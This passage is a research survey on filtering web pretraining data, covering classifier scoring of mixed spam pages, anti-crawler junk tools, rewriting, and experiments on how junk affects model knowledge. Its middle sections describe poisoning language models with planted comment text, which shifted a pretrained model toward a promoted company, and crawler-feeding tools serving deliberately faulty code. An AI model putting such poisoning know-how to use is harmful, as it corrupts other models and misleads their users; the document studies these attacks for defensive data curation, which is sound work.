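Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced the model with a table of how often each token occurs in the corpus. They calculated the average log frequency of each page's tokens and the standard deviation of the frequencies, then discarded pages far from the typical values. Normal prose mixes very common words such as "the" with rarer nouns and verbs. Among the pages with an unusual standard deviation, the team found many lists of nouns with no sentence structure, which resemble keyword stuffing.

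Processing 6 billion tokens took 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity, and models trained on the filtered data did better on average across 20 tests. Pages that mix keywords with good prose remain a problem because the prose dilutes the keywords' effect, as it does with Gopher's rules.

### How an abstract carries its keywords

The same thing happens in fastText. The program stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, averages the vectors on the page and multiplies the average by a set of weights. This gives the same raw score as scoring each word separately and averaging the scores. The function 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−score)) then converts the raw score into a probability between 0 and 1.

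Suppose that the abstract's words average +3 and the keywords average −5. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the word pairs that DCLM's classifier also uses. The two versions of the soil chemistry page then score

(300 × 3 + 100 × −5) ÷ 400 = +1, a probability of .73

(300 × 3 + 300 × −5) ÷ 600 = −1, a probability of .27.

A threshold of .5 keeps the first page and removes the second. Real thresholds are rarely .5, because builders usually choose the share of pages to keep and set the threshold to match. The next table shows how many keywords the abstract could contain at other thresholds.

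| Lowest probability the builder accepts | Most keywords the page can contain |
|---|---|
| .88 | About 40 |
| .50 | 180 |
| .12 | 500 |
| .018 | 2,100 |

Some real thresholds are lower still. An example from the pipeline of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, uses about .00001 for pages on education and jobs. In the invented example, the keywords alone would pass that threshold, with a probability of .007. A real classifier might score such a list far lower, so a builder should test it on some keyword lists.

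Scoring passages separately would avoid the averaging. The abstract alone scores .95 and the keywords alone score .007. But dropping every page with one low-scoring passage would also remove papers with long tables or bibliographies, so trimming those pages or checking them more closely is better.

An abstract's score depends on the classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subjects and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave science some of the highest scores. DCLM's classifier was trained on informal explanations as examples of good text, so it may give academic prose lower scores.

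They also tested the effect of style by having a language model reword 100,000 FineWeb pages to read like Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's scorer rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the two Nemotron-CC scorers' averages rose slightly more. Depending on the scorer, about 5 to 7% of pages went from below the threshold of 3 to above it. Some of the increase may be deserved, since rewording can also remove clutter.

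Part of the problem is the language model's grades, which are used to train the scorers. Three people graded each of 100 documents by the same criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The usual gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewording.

### Text planted in reader comments

Two studies from 2026 ran junk through complete filtering pipelines. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied text planted in the comment sections of genuine pages. They edited copies of Common Crawl pages rather than live websites, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words in total. They then put the pages through Dolma 3's filters.

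| Stage | Share of pages reaching the stage that pass | Share of all pages with comments still left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction keeps the planted text | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| English-language checks | 40.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 3.9% |

Each of the study's three filtering rates applies to the pages that passed the previous stage. The study's wording leaves this unclear, but the three rates multiply to 5.5%, which is the study's figure for all filtering.

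Most of the rejections had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted text. Many pages failed because they were not in English. Among the English pages that reached the quality classifier, nearly half passed with the planted text in place. This is the closest direct test of a mixed page, but it is an easier case for the spammer than the soil chemistry page because the planted text was short and fluent.

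Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages, so if someone could post on every page with comments, about 0.13% of all pages would carry planted text into the corpus. This is an upper estimate. In the study's breakdown by comment system, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account, and counting only those would lower the figure to about 0.03%. Sites may also block automated comments or delete them later.

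The team then tested whether such text changes a model. It trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text plus planted claims that one company was better than a competitor. Afterwards it measured how often each model gave a higher probability to answers favouring the promoted company. For the largest model, the results were:

| Share of training tokens that were planted | After pretraining | After further training on instructions |
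|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Planted text making up one token in 100,000 was enough to shift the pretrained model by 11 percentage points. Later training on following instructions, which included no planted text, removed most of the effect. The remaining effect is small enough to be chance, since each result is based on 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies. The smallest model kept more of the bias, about 7 points at the highest rate of planted text.

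Even the lowest rate involves a great deal of repetition. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, and the planted text for each pair of companies came from only 40 short passages. Each passage must have appeared hundreds of times. A spam campaign that repeats one claim across thousands of pages could resemble this, while a varied list of keywords makes no claim for a model to learn. (A later section covers attacks that need only a small number of documents.)

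### Endless mazes and broken code

Some website owners who object to AI training now use tools that feed junk to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied several of these tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Nepenthes traps a crawler in an endless maze of linked pages. It generates their text with a Markov chain, which picks each word from those that tend to follow the previous ones, so short stretches look normal but the whole makes no sense. Poison Fountain serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors.

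Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running tools of this kind in the first half of 2026. The team rebuilt the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines and measured how much of each kind of text the pipelines kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze pages stored by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
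| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| A raw sample of Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's rules removed 97% of the maze pages, which is a good result for filters that use little compute. The few that pass do reach real corpora. The researchers found one maze page among more than 443 million documents in the released version of FineWeb, about as many as the 3.0% pass rate predicts. DCLM's results are more worrying because its pipeline kept a much larger share of the maze pages than of the raw crawl. Only 28% of the raw sample was in English, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

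Most of the Poison Fountain text that the filters removed failed Gopher's rule about words without letters, which removed an even larger share of real technical documentation. The filters removed none of the text for being false. DCLM's classifier, tested separately, scored 42.6% of the false text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's scorer also gave the false text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb pages, 1.21 against 1.14, though both are far below the usual threshold of 3.

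For code, the team used the filters from StarCoder2, an open code model, which apply rules about structure and format rather than a trained quality classifier. The filters kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Three people checked 164 of the Poison Fountain files and found that 66.5% contained invented or misused functions or broken logic. Among the checked files that the filters kept, 65.2% had these faults, so filtering barely changed the share of faulty files.

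Zhang and colleagues did not train models on any of this output, so its effect on a model's abilities is unknown. The code result also depends on someone uploading the files to public repositories, where StarCoder2's data came from. For mixed scholarly pages, the main lesson is that these filters score text on its form, so a copied abstract with an altered result would probably score as well as the original.

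### Better test results without better prediction

Critics have also questioned what the scores measure. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text filtered with increasing strictness. The classifier was modeled on the one used for GPT-3 and took pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text. As the filter discarded more text, the models' average accuracy on 13 tests first rose and then fell.

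Gao attributed the fall to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The strictest filters kept pages that superficially resembled the good examples and discarded other kinds of good writing. Pages resembling abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, became much rarer as the filter tightened, and accuracy on questions about medical research dropped soon afterwards. A classifier trained on poorly chosen examples of good writing can therefore discard copied abstracts whether or not they have spam attached.

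DCLM's best result came from a filter that kept only 10% of pages, but this does not contradict Gao. DCLM trained its classifier on different examples of good pages, and the published comparison includes no filter that kept less than 10%, so scores might also fall with stricter filtering.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025) tested the common belief that a classifier works by finding web pages similar to its good examples. They used several sets of good examples and trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller selections from a web corpus. Accuracy on a test of school science questions generally improved as the selection became stricter. Loss on the good examples should also have kept falling if the selected pages were becoming more like them, but with most sets it fell and then rose. With two of these sets, the strictest selections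 gave a higher loss than no filtering.

The explanation lies in how a classifier ranks pages. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary pages gives a page the score

share of good set ÷ (share of good set + share of web),

where each share is how common that kind of page is. Suppose that clear explanations make up 20% of the good set and 10% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. The explanations score .20 ÷ .30 = .67, and the physics problems score .02 ÷ .021 = .95. A strict threshold keeps only the physics problems, even though explanations are ten times as common in the good set.

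This helps with passing tests. When the researchers divided a good set into tenths by score, the highest-scoring tenth was closest to the science questions. Another method chose web pages to match the whole good set. With one general-purpose good set, it reduced loss on the good examples more than a classifier did, but gave worse test results.

The examples of good text used to train DCLM's classifier are largely questions and answers, and so are many of the tests, so part of its improvement in test scores may come from selecting pages that resemble the tests. Someone building a general assistant may still want such pages. The resemblance would matter more for a model meant to read scientific papers, whose builder should also measure loss on a varied collection of papers.

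There is a strong case for classifiers all the same. In a further pair of DCLM comparisons, adding the fastText filter raised the 22-test average by 2.7 points with one training setup and 4.4 with another. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of classifiers is in removing bad pages, not in finding a small set of excellent ones. Keyword lists should be an easy target, because they are common on the web and almost absent from any good set. On this view, a builder worried about spam should use a moderate threshold that removes the worst pages and loses less scientific text. (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) asks whether large models need filters at all, which the next section covers.)

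### CuraWeb's mix of rules and models

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined loose rules with several separate scores. It started with 184.9 billion English documents crawled between 2013 and 2024. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and removing pages from a list of spam and adult web addresses left 39.1 billion.

The team then changed Gopher-style rules that were removing too much technical text. They dropped five and loosened three. For example, they lowered the share of a page that must be alphabetic from 80% to 26%. The new rules kept 87.3% of the documents, while the usual ones would have kept 32.6%.

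Looser rules let in more junk, so a model with 300 million parameters then scored every page on nine qualities. It had been trained to imitate scores that GPT-4o gave to 500,000 documents. The team dropped any page that scored too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. This cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to about 23.3 billion and removed adult pages at a much higher rate than average. Removing duplicates left 6.4 billion. The team sampled the final corpus from these, favouring pages that scored well for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning, and pages unlike the others.

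Models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, gave these averages over ten tests:

| Corpus | Average | MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| DCLM | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7 | 36.3 |
| Dolma 3 | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3 | 28.0 |

CuraWeb still led DCLM, by about 2 points, when the team extended both runs to a trillion tokens. Leaving out the model-based filter hardly changed the test results, but they got worse when the team stopped removing pages with similar meanings or stopped weighting the sampling. The sampling also uses the model's scores, so the scores seem to help more when used to weight pages than when used to filter them out.

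CuraWeb sends science, mathematics and code pages straight to the scoring model, skipping the hand-written rules. The soil chemistry page would probably take this route. Separate scores give the pipeline a better chance of catching it than one overall score would, because good writing cannot make up for a failing safety score. But each score covers the whole page, so the abstract might also dilute the keywords' effect on the safety score. Li and colleagues did not test mixed pages.

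### Rewriting pages instead of dropping them

A strict filter throws away most of the crawl, including useful information in badly written pages. Some builders therefore have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that Nemotron-CC's builders applied Wikipedia-style rewriting only to text that had already passed their filters. Applying it to rejected pages could recover more information, but the model would also be rewriting much more spam.

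Rewriting takes a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about 2 operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about 6 to train on one. Reading a page and writing a new version of the same length therefore costs about 4 operations per parameter for each token:

cost of rewriting ÷ cost of training once on the result ≈ (4 × size of rewriter) ÷ (6 × size of trained model).

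If the two models are the same size, rewriting text takes two-thirds as much computation as training on the result. If the rewriter has 70 billion parameters and the trained model has 7 billion, rewriting would take nearly seven times as much computation as training. By the same rule, grading a page with a scorer the size of FineWeb-Edu's takes less than a thousandth of the computation of rewriting it with the 70-billion-parameter model. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest better filtering as a cheaper alternative to creating more high-quality text. In one of their experiments, a second, much stricter round of filtering raised accuracy from 50.1% to 53.8%, though they did not compare it with rewriting.

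To test what rewriting does to planted text, Graf and colleagues added several kinds of junk to pages that had passed Dolma 3's filters, then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Each test used 257 to 310 documents.

| Planted text | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Instructions repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

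Rewriting removed nearly all the obvious junk but kept about two-thirds of the promotional claims, now in encyclopedic prose. Since Wikipedia-style wording also raises quality scores, a false claim could score higher on the next filter after rewriting than it did before. No study here measures the two effects together, but they probably combine when a builder scores pages again after rewriting.

The study did not test keyword lists, which fall somewhere between random characters and complete claims. The rewriter might leave them out, or it might try to turn them into sentences and invent a connection between a gambling site and a soil experiment, particularly if the first keywords are in the same paragraph as the end of the soil chemistry abstract. Duplicate removal would probably also miss the rewritten abstract, because its wording would no longer match the journal's.

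Trimming scholarly text is safer than rewriting it. A builder who does rewrite such pages could catch many of the errors the rewriter adds by trimming the pages first, keeping each original alongside the new version, and checking that names, numbers and conclusions still match. These steps would not catch claims that were already false in the original.

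## Testing what junk does to ability and knowledge

Every filter discards some good text, so model builders need to know how much harm the junk would do if it stayed. Experiments disagree, in large part because they differ in model size, length of training and kind of junk. In one set, models trained on an unfiltered crawl ended up better than models trained on filtered versions of it. In another, junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of about 20. None of these experiments used pages that mix spam with scholarly text, so the effect of such pages on a model can only be inferred.

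### What a fair test needs

A fair test trains two models with the same design, adds junk to the training data of only one, and gives both the same tests. The junk can either replace good text or be added to it. Suppose the clean run uses 100 billion tokens. If junk replaces 10% of them, the amount of computation stays the same, but only 90 billion good tokens are left, and any drop in ability could come from the missing 10 billion. If junk is added until it makes up 10% of the total, all the good text stays, but training takes about 11% more computation. Replacement shows what a builder with a fixed budget would lose, while addition comes closer to isolating the junk's harm.

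Testing several doses of junk shows whether the harm grows steadily or starts suddenly. Testing several model sizes is just as important, because some effects appear only in small models. Loss on clean text is the most precise measure, but it doesn't always change in step with test scores, so it's best to report both. If a model that has already finished training is trained further on junk, a control model needs the same amount of further training on ordinary text, because any further training can change a model.

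### When an unfiltered crawl wins

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* examines which version of a crawl gives the best model if the builder can choose any model size and train for as long as helps. Three Stanford researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl collected before 2023. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and training could repeat the same sample many times. They mainly measured average loss on three cleaner collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic texts.

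They applied five filters to the smallest sample:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two English stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's full set of rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline, with its quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

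The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computation but the best with the most. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point earlier in training. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on the first four filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

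Part of this result comes from how little text the strict filters left. A model with a billion parameters soon learns all it can from 14 million tokens, even good ones. The researchers therefore gave the DCLM version 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. But most of what the filters discarded was probably not spam. The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, including good pages in other languages. The experiment shows that the discarded text as a whole was useful, but not that the spam in it was harmless.

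Larger samples need much more training before the unfiltered text gives better results. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook the best RefinedWeb result after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over a 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text never overtook the best RefinedWeb result on the largest sample.

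The researchers extended this trend to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens under two assumptions: 600 training tokens per parameter, or four passes over the data. Both put the crossover with RefinedWeb near 10^30 operations. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the crawl about 42 times over. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The paper estimates that the largest known training runs used about 5 × 10^26 operations, based on 2025 figures, and cites a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The crossover would therefore take about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known runs and ten times the 2030 forecast. The samples behind these estimates were at least 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl.

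For anyone training a model today, then, the study is a reason to loosen filters as budgets grow, and it says directly that filtering still matters when computation is scarce. It has other limits that matter for spam:

- **Duplicates.** Small random samples understate repetition, as they did in the FineWeb experiments.
- **AI-written text.** The crawl predates 2023, so it probably contains little of it.
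- **Factual errors.** The researchers made only a brief check of how much of the crawl is false.
- **Training methods.** They tested one standard kind of model, with no weighting of the data and no later training to follow instructions.

### Random strings and shuffled pages

The same team then added two kinds of artificial junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was made-up words of three to eight random letters, drawn from a list of 10,000. The other was additional crawled pages with their words shuffled.

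The smallest model did worse with either shuffled pages or random strings in its training data. At 330 million parameters, the models given shuffled pages eventually did better than the model without them, except at the highest dose, where the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original sample. At that dose, the loss was still falling when training stopped. Random strings helped less, but the gap between models trained with them and models trained on the clean sample alone narrowed as models grew.

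The shuffled pages probably helped because they contained new information. If "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled, "France" and "Paris" still occur together. A keyword list is similar in form, but it would teach a model less if it repeated the same few phrases. The shuffled pages also had a drawback that the average loss does not show. At a dose of twice the original sample, their advantage disappeared for the first token of a document, when the model has no earlier words from which to infer whether the text is shuffled.

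Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, ran a similar test on 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They added random tokens to an 8-billion-token corpus until the noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20% noise. Some of that increase came from having less clean text in the same number of training steps. They argue that random tokens look nothing like real text, so a model can learn how to treat them without changing its predictions elsewhere.

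The models' average score on four text-classification tests hardly changed either. It was 71.16 without noise and 71.26 with 20% noise. The only clear drop came with another kind of noise, which drew about 95% of its tokens from a band of roughly 2,000 in a vocabulary of about 50,000. With 5% of this noise, the average fell to 69.78, even though the model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on 5% ordinary noise. Noise from a narrow set of tokens is arguably closer to keyword stuffing than ordinary noise is. But the drop is weak evidence of harm, because it vanished when Ru and colleagues used a slightly more complex classifier to read the models' output.

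### Facts that compete for space

A model can have low loss on general text and still fail to learn particular facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how well models learn facts by using invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because the values were random, a model could reproduce them reliably only if it had stored them, so the researchers could estimate how many bits it had stored.

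With no junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. The researchers then added junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. Almost none of these people appeared often enough for a model to learn anything about them. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, so training took eight times as long.

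The next table compares the useful knowledge stored with what models stored after 100 appearances and no junk.

| Appearances of each useful fact | With seven-eighths junk | Same, with a marker on the useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About one-twentieth | About half |
| 300 | About a third | About the same |
| 600 | About two-thirds | |
| 1,000 | About three-quarters | |

The recovery in the second column is less complete than it looks, because the baseline stays at 100 appearances. At 1,000 appearances, a model trained without junk would have stored roughly twice as much as the baseline, so the model trained with junk stored well under half of what it could have. The model with junk also trained for 80 times as long as the baseline.

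The marker was a single special token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li did not tell the model what the token meant, but the model learned that the text after it was worth storing. They suggest that a website's name could have the same effect.

Their junk was an unusually hard case because it had the same form as the useful text and nearly every biography in it was about someone new. When they replaced it with many variations on the biographies of only 1,000 people, the harm disappeared, even though junk still made up seven-eighths of the tokens. A spam campaign that repeats the same gambling phrases on thousands of pages looks more like this repetitive junk. The Slovak content farm, with its varied fragments of financial text, may be closer to the original junk.

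### Facts too rare to learn

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with ordinary web text from FineWeb-Edu. This web text was good, which shows that other text can keep a model from learning a fact even when none of it is junk.

The amount a model learned jumped suddenly, instead of rising gradually, as biographies made up more of its training data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training tokens, but learned about 80% of the facts in them when the biographies made up 40%. Below the threshold for this jump, more training barely helped. With a set of 320,000 biographies at 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters had still learned almost nothing after each person had appeared in training about 3,000 times.

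The explanation treats a model's capacity as a bag of limited size, which training fills with whatever reduces the overall loss most per unit of space. The more often a fact appears, the more learning it reduces the loss. Learning a rare fact reduces the loss less than further improvement on general web text would, so a small model doesn't learn it. A larger model has room for rarer facts after learning the most valuable patterns in web text.

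In one experiment, discarding half of the biographies while keeping their total share of the training tokens the same raised accuracy across the whole set from near zero to 37%, because each remaining person appeared twice as often. Keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it at almost zero.

In further tests, the frequency a fact needs fell roughly as

1 ÷ (model size)^1.15,

so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of released models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), using visits to Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often a fact appears online.

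The formula gives a rough estimate of how much larger a model would need to be to learn the same facts when spam replaces good text. If spam takes up 2.2% of the tokens, as one estimate for English suggests, every fact appears 2.2% less often, and the model would need to be about 2% larger. If spam takes up half, the model would need to be about 80% larger. These figures are minimums because they assume that the spam itself uses no capacity. At ordinary levels of spam, the facts at risk are those already close to the threshold, which could include many findings in specialist papers.

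### Tweets fed to finished models

The most alarming results come from models that had already finished training and were then trained further on junk. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this to four models using posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways. The first was short, very popular tweets, with long tweets that nobody had liked or shared as the control. For the second, a language model sorted tweets by quality, with junk including clickbait, promotional text and spam-like repetition.

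Each model was trained on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, repeated three times, and then briefly on instructions. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge and RULER. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, which the model answered after writing out its reasoning. RULER tests finding information in long texts.

| Text used for the extra training | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
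|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Half long and unpopular, half short and popular | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| Randomly chosen tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Tweets judged high quality | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 80% judged junk, 20% judged high quality | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| Tweets judged junk | 67.7 | 86.2 |

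Training on short, popular tweets clearly did damage, and more of them did more damage. But training on ordinary C4 pages caused more than half of the same drop on ARC-Challenge, so some of the drop comes from further training in general. In the rows on judged quality, which are the closest to spam, the harm almost vanished when one-fifth of the text was good.

Many of the errors came from the model skipping its reasoning. After training on short, popular tweets, it gave no reasoning in about three-quarters of its wrong answers, compared with 30% for a model trained on tweets that were merely short. The model may be imitating the tweets' style, which doesn't necessarily mean it has lost the underlying ability. But further training repaired only part of the damage. Even with ten times as many instructions as before, the model stayed about 17 points below its original ARC-Challenge score.

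The size of the effect also depends on the model and the training settings. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost only about 4 points on ARC-Challenge relative to its control. When Xing and colleagues made the updates to Llama ten times smaller, the gap on RULER between the model trained on junk and its control shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. A much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge when it answered without reasoning first, but this test had no control group.

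The study provides little evidence about spam spread thinly through pretraining data, and it is not presented as a test of that. Its results are mainly a warning for developers who update a finished model with freshly scraped text, because a small, concentrated batch of junk can then be the last data the model is trained on.

### Why the results differ

In the pretraining studies, small models suffer most. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the models that never benefited from unfiltered text had 15 million parameters, or 80 million with the largest sample. The threshold that Gu and colleagues found explains how this could happen, because a model with too little capacity has to leave something out. A builder who tests a filter on a small model might therefore wrongly conclude that the full-sized model needs the same filter.

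The effect of junk also depends on how often useful text is repeated. The unfiltered crawl gave better results only after enough training, often with many passes over the same text, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk did less harm as useful facts appeared more often. Real pretraining usually has few such repeats. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully documented training run, which used about 400 billion tokens and sampled no document twice. In a run like that, a finding from one soil chemistry paper might appear a handful of times, in the abstract, its copies and a few citations. In the biography experiments, junk did the most damage to facts that appeared 100 times, and facts as rare as the soil chemistry finding were not tested alongside junk.

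Junk does less harm when a model can easily distinguish it from good text. Random letters are obviously different from prose, but invented biographies look alike. Most keyword lists should be easy to recognise after a few words. Fluent promotional articles are harder to recognise, and a false statement in good academic prose may look no different from a true one.

### Junk that contradicts the truth

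Irrelevant text takes up a model's capacity and training time, while false text can teach it something wrong. A larger model trained for longer could overcome the first problem but still have the second. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives the example of a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn it.

The researchers roughly checked how common this is. They took questions from four subjects in the MMLU test (world religions, astronomy, college biology and medical genetics), searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Depending on the subject, they found on average 2.0 to 5.9 supporting pages and at most 0.23 refuting ones. The check is weaker evidence about product reviews or gambling advice, where spammers have more reason to write something false.

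They also worked out when filtering would help. In their simplified theory, a model's confidence in an answer equals that answer's share of the relevant training text. Suppose that a share *c* of this text is correct, and that a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the correct text and *b* of the false text. The correct share after filtering is

*c* × *a* ÷ (*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*).

The filter improves this share only if *a* is larger than *b*. If 90% of the text is correct, and the filter keeps half of the correct text and a tenth of the false text, the correct share rises to 98%. But some filters favour fluent false text. DCLM's classifier passed 42.6% of the false Poison Fountain text and 11.2% of real English pages. At those rates, the correct share would fall from 90% to 70%. The two rates come from very different kinds of text, so this only illustrates how a quality filter could make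 a model less accurate.

The keywords on the invented soil chemistry page don't contradict anything in the abstract. An altered copy of the abstract would be worse for the model's knowledge than the whole keyword list, particularly if few correct copies existed.

### What spam could do to the abstract beside it

The keywords could affect what a model learns from the abstract in two main ways. They could take up training that would have been more useful on other text, or they could teach the model to give less weight to academic prose that appears with spam. No study described here tests such pages separately, but the way training works makes some outcomes more likely than others.

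Spam certainly wastes some training computation, but the amount is small. In the version of the page with 100 keywords, at least a quarter of the computation spent on the page goes to spam. If one document in 10,000 were like this and of average length, the loss would be a few thousandths of a percent of the whole run's computation. The keywords might also take up some of the model's capacity, but a list that recurs on thousands of pages takes little capacity to learn, and a list in random order contains little to learn beyond which words tend to appear.

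Whether the model discounts the abstract depends partly on the order of the text, because a model predicts each token from earlier ones. On the soil chemistry page, the abstract comes first, so the model predicts it without having seen the keywords, as it would on a clean page. The spam therefore can't signal that the abstract is unreliable. The model can learn from this page that adult keywords sometimes follow an abstract, which is a problem for its output (the subject of the next section).

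If the keywords came first, they could act as a label. Allen-Zhu and Li found that marking junk works as well as marking useful text, provided that all the junk carries the same marker. A model might similarly learn that text following adult keywords is rarely worth storing, but only if such text were usually worthless. When a real abstract follows the spam, predicting it well still reduces the loss, and clean copies elsewhere reinforce the same facts. A more plausible risk is that the model learns a rare finding mainly alongside spam and recalls it less readily when asked an ordinary question. None of these studies tests this.

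Unrelated text often precedes an abstract even when the page itself is clean. *OPEN-1B* joined documents end to end, with a special token between them, and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. The model could use everything earlier in the window, so it might predict a soil chemistry abstract just after reading a recipe or a casino advertisement. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) prevented this by blocking the model from using text from other documents in the same window. This improved test results and made training 25% faster for a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

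So unrelated context seems to do some harm, though Gao and colleagues were not studying spam. Their remedy depends on knowing where one document ends and the next begins, and a mixed page has no such boundary between the abstract and the keywords unless a dataset builder splits the page first.

### Labelling where text came from

A builder can also keep doubtful text and label it with its source. MeCo, the main method that Gao and colleagues tested, puts the name of the host, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model receives the name as input but is not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training has no labels, so that the model also works without them.

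Training on labelled text and finishing with an unlabelled stage raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's average on ten tests from 55.7 to 56.7, using 160 billion tokens of DCLM text. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Without the final unlabelled stage, the average fell to 50.3 when the model was tested without labels. Each figure comes from a single training run.

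The labels also changed how the finished model behaved. On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can link a source to the quality of its text. It doesn't show that the model trusts reliable sources more, because the model might only have learned that short factual answers tend to follow a trivia site's address.

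Another result supports that caution. Replacing each host's name with a random string worked just as well in training, so labels showing which documents shared a host were enough, even without respected names. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn for itself which groups of documents deserve more attention, as with the marked biographies, or may better organise the training text, but they did not determine which.

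Later work disagrees about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that labeling text with web addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and labels for topic or format did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports a similar saving from quality scores too, but only when the scores were finely graded. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. This is probably because labels that reveal these properties give a model less practice at inferring them from the words.

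At least one released model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was pretrained with such labels, which gave each text's type, language, domain and source before the text itself.

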